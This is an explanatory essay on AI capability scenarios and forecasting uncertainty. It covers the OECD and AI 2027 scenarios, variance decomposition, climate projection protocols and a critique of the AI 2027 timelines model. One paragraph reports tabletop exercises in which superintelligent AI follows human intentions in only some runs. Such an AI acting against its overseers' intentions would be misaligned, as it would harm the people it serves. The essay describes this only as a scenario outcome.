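| Progress Stalls | levels off at twice the 2025 length | 4 hours | speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress Slows | each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | doubles every seven months | 24 days | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress Accelerates | each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | over a month | cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

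Each day in the table is a full 24 hours, because Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes. So 24 days is 576 hours, or about three and a half months of full-time work. Yet their description of the same scenario mentions professional tasks that take a person roughly a month.

Nine capability indicators define the scenarios more broadly: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition (monitoring one's own reasoning), knowledge and memory, vision, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence. Each runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best AI systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine, and the scores stay the same if progress stalls. If progress slows, language rises to 4, while social interaction, problem solving and metacognition reach 3. If progress continues, most scores reach 4, but social interaction and the two physical skills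 reach only 3. If progress accelerates, the physical skills reach 4 and everything else reaches 5.

Hobbs and colleagues call these scores hypothetical, and no formula connects them to the task lengths. The scale is also coarse. Knowledge, learning and memory share one score, although AI systems in 2025 were excellent at retrieving facts and could barely learn anything new after training. Eight variants partly compensate for this by changing a few scores at a time. In "Forgetful AI", for example, progress continues in most respects but memory stays at 3, which also limits social interaction and problem solving.

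Hobbs and colleagues judge plausibility by listing evidence for and against each scenario. The evidence for acceleration is that programmers already use AI widely and that AI has found better algorithms for training AI. The evidence against it is a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%, although two other studies found speedups of 26% and 30%. Gains from larger models might already be weakening, which would support a stall, but past experience suggests that researchers will keep finding better methods. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to rule out any of the four scenarios.

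Almost any reasonable scenario would meet this standard, and the historical analogues make it only slightly stricter. They show that technologies have stalled, slowed, continued and accelerated, but we can't tell from four hand-picked cases how often each happens. Farmer and Lafond's records of 53 technologies would be a better guide to that.

The stall scenario was out of date almost at once. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and the OECD published their paper in February 2026. For that same month, the Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon, three times what the scenario projected for 2030. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks. If the time horizon then kept doubling every 129 days, METR's recent estimate, it would have passed the two days in the Progress Slows scenario by the end of October 2026. A scenario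 of slower growth can still turn out right, but it needs to start from a more recent estimate.

Acceleration depends heavily on one assumed number, a 10% speedup per doubling, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 with a 30% speedup and in 2034 with a 3% speedup. The AI Futures Project's dates depend on the same parameter.

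The OECD scenarios also include little about causes. In each one, Hobbs and colleagues mention that investment, public opinion or policy might be responsible instead of technical limits. The cause may not matter to a government that wants to know what AI will be able to do, but for a finance ministry, a stall caused by an investment crash would be very different from one caused by a treaty.

### When the middle becomes the prediction

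When there are three scenarios, readers tend to take the middle one as the prediction, as many users of population projections do with the medium variant. Scenario writers often use an even number to discourage this. Hobbs and colleagues present four and assign them no probabilities, but they also report that the experts' own expectations for 2030 matched the middle two, Progress Slows and Progress Continues. This is useful to know, but it makes those two look like a forecast and the outer two look as if they were included only for completeness. The name "Progress Continues" probably adds to this effect because it sounds like the default.

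Users can also make an implicit forecast by discarding scenarios. Britain's health department adapted the Government Office for Science's set of five for its own planning. Its staff treated high AI capability as a baseline and dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows. They may well be right about capability, but their plans are now untested against slower progress.

### From 512 combinations to about ten

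The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, tried to account for more of the drivers. Its staff listed 25 parameters that could change important decisions about AI and narrowed them to nine, aiming for ones that were as causally independent as possible. They turned each into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For example, the answer on automated AI research is yes if AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times as fast. With thresholds this precise, readers can check later which scenario came closest.

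Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations. The staff looked at pairs and triplets of answers and removed those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The four exclusions they describe would leave 210 combinations. They narrowed the set to about ten by grouping similar combinations and deciding which storylines it had to include. Most of the selection therefore depended on judgement, even though it began with a complete list.

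The exclusions are debatable. The Centre left out the case in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, don't lead to large-scale misuse. It considers this case plausible but less relevant to policymakers. Leaving it out is reasonable for emergency planning, but a minister deciding whether to restrict open models would see only scenarios in which they do harm. The Centre also excluded an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it doubted that governments would make AI a security priority without the rapid gains from automation. The Government Office for Science, however, reports that countries already increasingly treat AI as a national security matter.

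The Centre changed its set of scenarios after twenty outside experts reviewed the drafts. The arms-race scenario originally ended in open conflict, but some experts thought a long standoff was more likely, so the Centre included both endings.

The Centre estimated numbers to fit the stories. The compute used in the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the scenarios where AI plateaus and 3.5-fold in those where it takes off, and growth later slows in every scenario. These numbers make the stories easier to compare, but unlike the results of a model such as *GATE*, they can't show whether a story's assumptions lead to its ending.

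### One story in detail

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company whose AI takes over more and more of its research. China steals the company's model and races to catch up. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race goes on, and in the other, the company slows down.

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, four people wrote the scenario's content, drawing on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants. They worked forward one period at a time, asking what would happen next. Hundreds more people reviewed the text, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a more engaging style.

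AI 2027 roughly follows the timeline its authors said they considered most likely (their mode). Their median date for human-level AI was somewhat later because of the long tail of possible delays. The title is easy to misread as a firmer prediction than they intended, since even the most likely year can have, say, an 80% chance of being wrong. Their forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again during 2026.

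A single story can show how one event leads to another, which a table of scores can't. In *AI 2027*, the theft of the model makes the company's lead less secure, which pressures it to move faster and take more risks with safety. Readers can dispute each link, and others have graded the early ones against actual events. The AI Futures Project also offers to pay for corrections and for good alternative scenarios. But the detail may make the story seem more likely than it is, and one story can't show the range of what might happen.

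The group's own exercises give a better idea of the range of outcomes. Participants start from the story's situation in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The AI Futures Project chose this moment because it is the last one in the story that feels close to "a robust prediction". In more than 30 runs, the exercise has usually ended in superintelligence, but the AI follows human intentions in only some of them. China invades Taiwan in some runs, and a few end in a world war. The participants aren't a random sample, and the frequency of an outcome isn't its probability, but the variety of endings from one starting point is a good reason not to rely on any single one.

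Reading several scenario sets together helps, but the sets are not fully independent, because some of the same people contributed to more than one. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027* with two others, advised the Centre for Future Generations, as did Hobbs and Docherty. Hobbs also advised the Government Office for Science, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed *AI 2027* and gave the OECD an interview. If all these people have overlooked the same driver, it will probably be missing from every set.

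## Why are projections said to be more uncertain, and when are they?

People often conclude that projections are more uncertain than forecasts because scenarios that start from the same place can end very far apart. A set of scenarios usually spans more outcomes than a forecast, but a single projection usually spans fewer because it takes the path of its driver as known.

The wide span is partly deliberate. OTexts' *4.5 Scenario forecasting*, a section of a textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, explains that other judgemental forecasts aim at a likely outcome, while each scenario may have a low probability. Planners commonly present a best case and a worst case alongside the middle one, so the set will look wide even if everybody understands the technology well. Projections also tend to extend further ahead. A climate projection for 2100 is more uncertain than a prediction for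 next year, but most of that difference comes from the lead time. A fair comparison needs the same outcome, lead time and data.

### Variance within and between scenarios

The law of total variance makes the comparison precise. Let Y be the outcome and X the path of the driver. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X]),

or, in words,

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between scenario means.

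The first term is the variance the outcome would have if the driver's path were known, averaged over the possible paths and weighted by their probabilities. It includes future shocks and response uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how the outcome responds to a given path. The second term is scenario uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the path. Neither term can be negative, so a projection's variance is, on average, no larger than the variance of the forecast that combines all the projections.

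In the two scenarios for solar modules, cumulative production grows by 37% or 10.5% a year. Ten years ahead, the log price has a mean of −1.21 and a standard deviation of about 0.51 in the fast scenario, and a mean of −0.38 and a standard deviation of about 0.46 in the slow one. The variances are 0.26 and 0.21, which average about 0.24. Each mean is 0.415 from their midpoint, so if the two scenarios are equally likely, the variance between them is 0.415², or 0.17. The total variance is 0.41, which gives a combined standard deviation of 0.64.

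| | Standard deviation of log price | 95% interval, relative to today's price | Sources of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow scenario | 0.46 | 28% to 170% | price shocks, error in ω |
| Fast scenario | 0.51 | 11% to 80% | price shocks, larger effect of error in ω |
| Trend forecast | 0.54 | 10% to 86% | price shocks, error in the trend, ordinary swings in production |
| Both scenarios, equally likely | 0.64 | 13% to 147% | price shocks, error in ω, which of the two paths production takes |

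Each projection therefore has a smaller standard deviation than the trend forecast, while the two together have a larger one.

The gap between 0.51 and 0.54 comes almost entirely from ordinary swings in production. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the yearly growth of cumulative production had a standard deviation of 0.133. Multiplying this by 0.38, the size of ω, gives swings of about 0.05 a year in the log price. Adding ten years of these swings to the fast scenario, with an allowance for error in the average growth rate, raises its standard deviation to 0.54. The trend forecast already includes the swings because the forecaster estimated the shocks from past prices, which the swings had affected.

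The gap between 0.54 and 0.64 comes instead from the probability assigned to the slow scenario. If production growth fluctuates only as it did in the past, independently from year to year, the slow scenario is more than four standard deviations below what the trend implies. Under the trend forecast, it is therefore practically impossible, while the combined figure gives it a 50% chance. With a 6% chance of the slow scenario, the combined standard deviation would be 0.54, the same as the trend forecast's. So the higher figure is right only for somebody who thinks a collapse in factory output is as likely as continued rapid growth.

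### Intervals that take the driver as known

In *5.6 Forecasting with regression*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos warn that intervals for scenario-based forecasts leave out uncertainty about the future values of the predictors, their word for drivers. Readers can easily mistake a projection's interval for a forecast's because both look the same on a chart.

Another section of the textbook, *9.3 Forecasting*, uses income to help predict consumer spending in the United States. Adding income narrows the prediction intervals because it explains some of the past variation in spending. But to produce the forecast, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos have to supply future income, and they assume it will grow at its historical average. Their interval doesn't allow for a recession that cuts incomes. Some of the narrowing reflects a real gain in knowledge about spending, but the interval now covers only the uncertainty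 that would remain if income grew as assumed.

The obvious remedy is to forecast the driver too, but Hyndman and Athanasopoulos note that this can be harder than forecasting the outcome directly. For solar modules, forecasting production brings no improvement, because allowing for ordinary uncertainty about it returns the projection to 0.54, the same as the trend forecast.

Tashman (2018), in *Beware of Standard Prediction Intervals for Causal Models*, calls intervals of this kind "erroneously narrow" unless the forecaster knows the future drivers or can control them. For example, a company that has already bought next year's chips can reasonably use an interval that treats its compute as fixed. An outsider who has to guess how many chips the company bought needs a wider interval, even if both use the same model.

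Forecast intervals also omit some sources of uncertainty. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a repost of an article by Hyndman, lists four sources: random errors, the estimated parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process that generated the past data will continue. The usual intervals for time series include only the first. Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998) observes that forecasts are often less accurate than the model's fit to past data would suggest. Farmer and Lafond's formula includes the first two sources, but their hindcasts still produced squared errors about twice as large as independent shocks would imply. A forecast may therefore have a narrower interval than a projection only because it omits more sources of uncertainty.

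### When one projection is less certain than the forecast

The law of total variance limits the variance of projections only on average. A particular scenario can have a wider interval than the forecast, especially if it sets the driver well outside its past range.

In a simple regression, the prediction interval widens as the assumed input moves away from its historical average. In Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's example, if income grows by its average of 0.72% in a quarter, the 95% interval for spending growth runs from −0.45% to 1.94%. If income grows by 10%, the interval is much wider, because the larger input multiplies any error in the estimated effect of income. Likewise, if cumulative production of solar modules grew by more than about 54% a year for ten years, the projection's standard deviation would exceed 0.54.

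The slow scenario has the narrowest spread in the table, even though its distance from past experience should make it uncertain too. The spread is narrow because Lafond and colleagues' equation has no separate time trend, so if production stopped altogether, the expected price would not change and errors in ω would have no effect. Adding a time trend allows for the possibility that part of the fall in price happens regardless of production. With the same size of shocks, the slow scenario's standard deviation then rises from 0.46 to more than 0.6, while the fast scenario's hardly changes. This makes the slow projection more uncertain than the trend forecast.

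The change is so large because the data contain little evidence about a sharp slowdown, and the narrower interval relies on an assumption in place of that evidence.

### How the balance changes with lead time

Scenario uncertainty matters more at longer lead times because scenarios take time to diverge. For solar modules, the variance between the two scenarios grows with the square of the lead time, while the variance from shocks grows linearly. If the scenarios are equally likely, scenario uncertainty makes up 14% of the total variance after two years, 42% after ten and 57% after twenty. At two years, the combined standard deviation is 0.22, the same as the trend forecast's.

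Climate scientists have studied this balance most closely. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, used temperature projections from 15 climate models, each run with a high, a medium and a low path for emissions. To each of the 45 runs they fitted a smooth curve covering 1950 to 2099, then split the variance into three parts:

- Internal variability is the variance of the fluctuations around the smooth curves. It represents natural variation that would occur whatever happened to emissions.
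- Model uncertainty, another name for response uncertainty, is the variance between the models' curves for the same emissions, averaged over the three scenarios. Models that had reproduced past warming well received more weight.
- Scenario uncertainty is the variance between the three scenarios' average curves.

The three emissions scenarios gave nearly identical global temperatures for about the first 30 years, until around 2025, because emissions take time to affect the climate. In the first decade, internal variability accounted for 40% to 60% of the total uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty, meaning disagreement between models, was the largest part almost everywhere. By the ninth, scenario uncertainty dominated over much of the globe, although model uncertainty was still larger at high latitudes.

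Whether more distant projections are more uncertain also depends on how uncertainty is measured. Hawkins and Sutton found that total uncertainty about global temperature kept growing with lead time, but as a fraction of the expected warming since 2000, it was smallest about 40 years ahead. The fraction falls at first because natural fluctuations stay about the same size while the warming grows. It rises later, when the widening spread between scenarios outweighs this effect. Unlike natural fluctuations, shocks to solar prices are permanent and accumulate.

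The split also shows which uncertainty research could reduce. Better climate models can reduce model uncertainty, and starting a model from the observed state of the oceans can improve forecasts for the first decade. In one study that Hawkins and Sutton cite, this halved the variance of the forecast errors. Climate science can't reduce scenario uncertainty in the same way, because future emissions depend on what people decide.

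### What later climate models changed

Hawkins and Sutton had only one run per scenario from each model, so they had to rely on smooth curves to separate natural fluctuations from the response to emissions. A fluctuation that lasted several decades could bend the curve and be mistaken for a difference between models.

Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, checked this with seven models that had each run the same scenario between 16 and 100 times from slightly different starting conditions. Averaging each model's runs cancels most of the natural fluctuations and leaves the model's response to the scenario. To measure the error in the older method, they applied it to several runs of a single model, treating each run as if it came from a different model. Because the true model uncertainty was then zero,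 any model uncertainty estimated with the method was error.

The error was at most 20% of the total uncertainty for global temperature and soon shrank, but it reached 50% in some cases for the British Isles. The original account of global temperature therefore still holds, with scenario uncertainty becoming the largest part by about mid-century. Regional results from the older method are less reliable and tend to exaggerate how much the models disagree.

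The shares also changed with the generation of models. For temperatures in 2045–2054, scenario uncertainty made up 65% of the total on average across the globe in the older collection of models that Lehner and colleagues used, but 26% in the newer one. By 2085–2094, the figures were 74% and 54%. The shares were lower in the newer collection partly because its models disagreed more about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, and partly because its scenarios began to diverge in 2015 instead of 2006 and so had less time to separate. Since the percentages depend on the models and the start date, there is good reason not to treat them as fixed properties of the climate.

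The importance of scenario uncertainty also depends on the outcome being projected. In the same simulations, it remained unimportant for rainfall in most places throughout the century, because natural variability and disagreement between models were so large. A reservoir planner could therefore learn little from comparing emissions scenarios, though the comparison would be important for someone concerned with temperature.

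Hawkins and Sutton acknowledge that their estimates are probably lower limits. They chose models based on data availability, and models can agree with one another and all be wrong. Their figures measure how much the models' results differ from one another, which may not match how far those results are from real temperatures. The share of uncertainty attributed to scenarios also depends on the three emissions paths they used, and a more extreme path would have increased it.

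### Why AI may differ

Scenario uncertainty could matter much sooner for AI than for climate, where decades separate a change in emissions from most of its effect on temperature. A company can train a new AI model in months, and in Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress also takes only months to make half of its adjustment to a change in compute growth.

Plans for the driver also change quickly. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI raised the compute spending it presented to investors by 43% between February and July. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported a smaller increase, also in July. The money can become harder to raise just as quickly. During a sell-off in AI investments, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*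 that by the end of October OpenAI had cut the target for a funding round by $10 billion, to about $20 billion.

These revisions are large in dollars but have a smaller effect on capability. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute, so if OpenAI had 43% more compute throughout, its models' time horizon would be about 38% longer. At a doubling time of seven months, that would bring each milestone forward by about three months.

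A lasting change in the growth rate matters more. If compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling, the time horizon after two years is shorter by a factor of about 3.5. Forecasters also disagree about which past trend to extend, and using METR's recent doubling time of 129 days instead of the older seven months makes the expected time horizon after two years 4.7 times as long. So both the driver (compute) and the response to it are important sources of uncertainty two years ahead, whereas a climate scientist could still ignore the choice of emissions scenario over that period.

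This comparison depends on the choice of scenarios. Whitfill and colleagues' two compute paths hardly differ before 2028, so an analyst who used only those would find almost no scenario uncertainty until then. That result would be only weak evidence that compute growth is predictable.

Feedback causes a more serious problem. Hawkins and Sutton could run every model with every emissions path, and they assumed that their sources of uncertainty didn't interact. In AI, a stronger response to compute may attract more investment in compute, which would make the two uncertainties difficult to separate.

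Suppose growth in log capability equals growth in log compute multiplied by the response of capability to compute. The response is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, and growth in log compute is equally likely to be 2 or 4.

| Relationship between response and compute growth | Possible growth in log capability | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1, 2, 2 or 4 | 1.19 |
| A strong response attracts investment, so compute always grows by 4 | 1 or 4 | 2.25 |
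| A strong response leads to a cap, so compute always grows by 2 | always 2 | 0 |

Under the law of total variance, the scenarios account for 47% of the variance in the first row, and the response accounts for the rest. In the second row, the total variance nearly doubles, and there is no longer a single way to divide it. Knowing either how fast compute grew or what the response was would make the outcome certain, so an analyst could attribute all the uncertainty to either the scenario or the response. In the third row, an extreme case, regulation cancels the uncertainty altogether.

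The same difficulty occurs in sensitivity analysis, where researchers often measure an input's importance by how much they expect the variance to fall when they fix it. *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025), a paper on biochemical models, states that the decomposition of variance behind this measure is unique if the inputs are independent. If they are not, the law of total variance still holds, but the share of variance attributed to the scenarios depends on what the analyst fixes. A published claim that, say, 60% of the uncertainty about AI comes from compute would mean little without a description of how investment and regulation respond to AI's progress. Climate research has this problem too, to some extent, since governments might cut emissions sooner if the world warmed faster than expected.

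### Why a spread of scenarios is not a prediction interval

The median prices in the two solar scenarios are 30% and 68% of today's. Even if production followed one of the two paths exactly, the price would have only about a 46% chance of falling between these medians. The gap between them doesn't account for the shocks, the error in ω, or the other paths production could take.

The same mistake is easy to make with dates. Whitfill and colleagues' range of 2029 to 2033 for a one-month time horizon describes the effect of a compute slowdown under one rule. It doesn't include the chance that the rule stops fitting, and the recent trend already points to an earlier date, around mid-2027.

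Quoting the full intervals helps, but their width still depends on which scenarios are included. Suppose an analyst adds a third solar scenario in which annual factory output stays at its present level, so the median price falls to 61% of today's. If all three scenarios are equally likely, the variance between them drops from 0.17 to 0.13, because two of them now lie close together. The added scenario makes the projection look less uncertain, even though the analyst has learned nothing about solar power.

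The middle of the spread has no special status either. The average of the original two log prices is equivalent to 45% of today's price, which is not the median in either scenario. Lehner and colleagues report that critics objected to Hawkins and Sutton's charts because they made the average across emissions scenarios look like a best estimate. Lehner and colleagues agreed and redrew the charts, since nobody had assigned probabilities to the scenarios and their average was no more likely than any one of them.

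Overlapping intervals can mislead in the opposite direction, by making the choice of scenario seem unimportant. Much of the width of the two solar intervals comes from shocks, such as a silicon shortage, that would affect the price in both scenarios. If the shocks are the same, they cancel when one price is divided by the other, and only the error in ω remains. Modules would then cost about 2.3 times as much in the slow scenario as in the fast one, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 3.0. If the model is right, a government choosing between the two paths can therefore be much surer of the ratio of the prices than of either price.

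Hendry and Pretis (2023), in *Analysing differences between scenarios*, explain that in a simple linear model with one driver, the difference between two scenarios is statistically significant whenever the estimated effect of the driver is. Even a tiny change in the driver passes the test, so the test adds no evidence beyond the original estimate. The test also can't show whether the effect would stay the same if somebody deliberately changed the driver.

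They illustrate the danger with simulated data in which an agency raises a policy variable and the public responds by offsetting it. The model projects a clear and lasting effect, but the actual outcome hardly changes. They compare this to the pandemic, when large parties and illegal travel partly offset lockdowns. Similarly, a sudden surge in government orders for solar modules might raise the price of silicon and lower module prices by less than the historical ω implies, which the interval from 1.7 to 3.0 does not account for.

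## How should scenario parameters be specified and reported?

A good test of a published projection is whether a stranger can calculate it again. The solar projections pass easily. Anyone with the growth rate of cumulative production and the estimates from past prices can reproduce the median price and its interval, then try a different growth rate. Most projections have more parameters, and a reader needs to know:

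- Each driver's unit and starting value. A month of human work is 167 hours to METR but about 730 hours in the OECD's scenarios. At a doubling time of seven months, that difference alone moves a "one-month" milestone by 15 months.
- The driver's path, either year by year or as a rule. Compute that grows tenfold by 2030 could grow steadily or jump in the last year, which would change the date of every milestone in between.
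- The source of each number, and whether it is a measurement, somebody's plan or a guess.
- Whether the number is fixed or comes from a probability distribution, and the shape of that distribution.
- Which parameters move together.
- What the modeller holds constant, including events that the projection assumes won't happen.
- The response model (the rule that turns drivers into outcomes), with the version of its code and data.
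- The results for each scenario separately.
- How much the results change when each parameter changes.

### Climate's common protocol

Climate researchers come closest to reporting all of this, because dozens of teams have to run the same scenarios for their models to be comparable. They start from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines about how societies might develop this century. The first describes a turn towards sustainable development, the second a continuation of past trends, the third rivalry between regions, the fourth widening inequality, and the fifth rapid growth powered by fossil fuels. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria keeps population and economic figures for each storyline in a public database.

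Next, researchers use integrated assessment models, which cover energy, the economy and land use, to turn a storyline and a level of climate policy into yearly emissions. Climate modellers then use those emissions, or the resulting gas concentrations, as inputs.

A reader can follow the climate scenario SSP2-4.5 from its population to its temperature and question any step. The "2" stands for the second storyline, in which the world has about 9 billion people in 2100. The "4.5" is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that human activity traps in the atmosphere by 2100. Carbon dioxide emissions stay near present levels until mid-century and then fall, and the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere reaches about 603 parts per million in 2100. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC estimated that this would lead to warming of 2.7°C by the last two decades of the century, with a very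 likely range of 2.1°C to 3.5°C.

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) organises the climate simulations, and its scenario group publishes a protocol for each round. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest protocol. The previous round, CMIP6, took from 2015 to 2020 to get from emissions to final climate simulations, so the first five projected years had already passed when the results came out. In the new round, every emissions path starts from the same historical figures for 2023, and the paths may diverge from 2026. They run to 2100, and simple rules extend them to 2500.

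The biggest technical change moves the carbon cycle from the scenario into the response model. In CMIP6, the protocol fixed the concentration of carbon dioxide, so every model that ran SSP2-4.5 had 603 parts per million in 2100. In CMIP7, most models will start from emissions and calculate how much carbon the oceans, plants and soils absorb. The results will probably spread more widely because they will include uncertainty about the carbon cycle that the old protocol left out. A reader who compared the two rounds without knowing this might conclude that scientists had become less sure about the climate.

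Van Vuuren and colleagues limit the change to carbon dioxide, while methane and nitrous oxide keep fixed concentrations. Models that can't simulate the carbon cycle may still use a fixed concentration of carbon dioxide. The protocol asks teams that switch to run at least one scenario with both methods, which will show how much of any difference comes from the method.

The protocol also states that climate change does no damage to the economy or the population in any scenario, an assumption readers could otherwise easily miss. The assumption is deliberate, because other researchers will use the simulations to estimate that damage. But it makes the hottest scenario the least realistic, because a world that warmed that much would probably have a smaller economy and lower emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption has its largest effect in that scenario. They also warn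 that the storylines are only illustrative, since many different societies could produce the same emissions.

The range of scenarios has changed too. According to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, the highest emissions path is now lower than in earlier sets, and the lowest no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout the century. Warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 on the highest path if climate sensitivity is high. Harris lists the defining features of the other scenarios in *The Carbon Dioxide Removal implications of the new CMIP7 future emission scenarios*. "Low", for example, aims for 2°C in 2100 with net-zero emissions of all greenhouse gases. "Medium-to-Low" follows the "Medium" path until 2050 and then aims for net-zero carbon dioxide by 2100.

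Harris also noticed that his charts didn't quite match those in the protocol. Van Vuuren and colleagues had drawn theirs as illustrations while the data files were still in development. Researchers who report only that they used the "Low" scenario could therefore mean either set of numbers. They should also name the data file and its version.

The final data are public, but a fairly small group chose them. In *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, Pielke counts 29 creators of the dataset, 16 of them from IIASA or the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Publishing the data lets outsiders check the numbers but gives them little say in which scenarios thousands of later studies will use.

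### The International Energy Agency's assumptions

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, publishes scenarios every year and describes how they differ. Its *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) gives the 2026 definitions. The Current Policies Scenario includes only the policies firmly in place in August 2026 and assumes that temporary ones expire. The Stated Policies Scenario adds official proposals, extends temporary policies and assumes that new technologies spread faster.

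The cut-off date is particularly useful because readers can use it to see which laws came too late for the scenarios to include. But the two scenarios differ in several ways at once. If solar power grows faster under Stated Policies, a reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from the extra policies and how much from the more optimistic view of technology. Separating these effects would take a third run that changed only the policies or only the view of technology.

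Conflict in the Middle East has restricted energy exports from the Gulf, and the IEA's 2026 scenarios also assume that ships will pass freely through the Strait of Hormuz by the end of 2027. In a separate Low Hormuz Case, the IEA examines how the world would manage without those supplies. This is a good way to handle a doubtful assumption because readers who don't share it can consult the other case.

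Some numbers are easier to compare across scenarios than others. EnergyAI's *IEA World Energy Outlook 2025 (WEO-2025)*, a set of notes on the previous edition, gives the oil price in each scenario in 2024 dollars. From $79 a barrel in 2024, the price rises to $106 by 2050 under Current Policies, but falls to $76 under Stated Policies and to $25 in a scenario where the world reaches net-zero emissions. The IEA's *Context and scenario design* explains that all the scenarios in that edition share the same economic growth. This makes the effect of energy policy easier to see, but a fourfold difference in the oil price would surely affect some economies. Because the IEA states this assumption, readers can at least see that the scenarios leave out that effect.

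Scenarios can also change while keeping their names, so anyone comparing editions needs to check the definitions first. In the 2026 edition, warming in the Net Zero scenario peaks just below 1.7°C and stays above 1.5°C for decades, because emissions have remained high. The 2026 edition also no longer includes the Announced Pledges Scenario, which was in the 2024 edition.

### The dispute over AI 2027's timelines model

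AI forecasters have no common protocol, but some publish their parameters and code. In support of *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a leading company would build a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its compute, the company could run 30 times as many of these AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The simpler of their two methods extended METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, using these values from Lifland:

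| Parameter | Central value | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting time horizon | 15 minutes | none |
| Time horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years of work | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Chance that doublings get faster | 45% | none |
| Reduction in each doubling time, if they do | 10% | none |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |

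Lifland and Jurkovic gave a reason for each estimate. They also stated their conditions, which included no large-scale war or pandemic, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supply chains. For their second, more complicated method, they reported a correlation of 0.7 between the difficulties of the remaining steps. They disclosed far more than most AI forecasters do, which gave critics many details to examine.

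The most thorough critic was a pseudonymous computational physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025. The write-up described the accelerating curve only in words, so titotal worked out the equation:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)).

Here H₀ is the starting time horizon, T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the fraction by which each doubling time is shorter than the one before. With an α of 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. As t approaches T₀/α, the bracket approaches zero and the time horizon grows without limit. With the published values, t reaches T₀/α after 45 months, around the end of 2028.

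That date doesn't depend on the starting time horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. On this curve, going from 15 minutes to ten years of work takes 16 doublings, or 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds would take 52 doublings but only 45 months, so a starting horizon 60 billion times shorter would delay the superhuman coder by eight months. When a Reddit user ran the published code with this starting value, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026. The median was 2035, because the model also includes curves that don't accelerate.

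In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the AI Futures Project argued that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. An AI with a 15-nanosecond time horizon would be much further back on the same curve. By my calculation using that rule, its first doubling would take about 16 years, and it would need 159 years to reach a 15-minute horizon.

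This answers the objection, but the published code did not link the two numbers. Anyone who changed only the starting value got an absurd result without a warning, so a report should state which parameters need to be changed together.

The two sides still disagree about whether doublings get easier. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the same METR measurements to show how little the data constrained the forecast. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 one implied an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed, and also called the recent speed-up weak evidence for its curve. It still concluded, on conceptual grounds, that it should have given acceleration more than a 45% chance. The curve therefore rests mainly on judgement, and readers who doubt that judgement have good reason to discount the dates.

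### What the published code made possible

Because the code was public, titotal could run the model backwards from 2025. The model implied that AI research in 2022 had gone at about 0.6 times its normal speed, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. Jurkovic himself estimated that such tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

The cause was a mistake in the code. The model raises the speed of research gradually, from 1.1 times normal at the start to 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives. At the halfway point, the code set the speed to the geometric mean of those two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the gains above normal speed, 0.1 and 7.5, which gives a gain of 0.87 and a speed of 1.87. Correcting this moved the median arrival date nine months later.

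The AI Futures Project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Their corrections and suggestions, along with a few of the group's own, moved Lifland's median under the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Few readers could have found the mistake from the write-up, which said only that the speed would rise exponentially.

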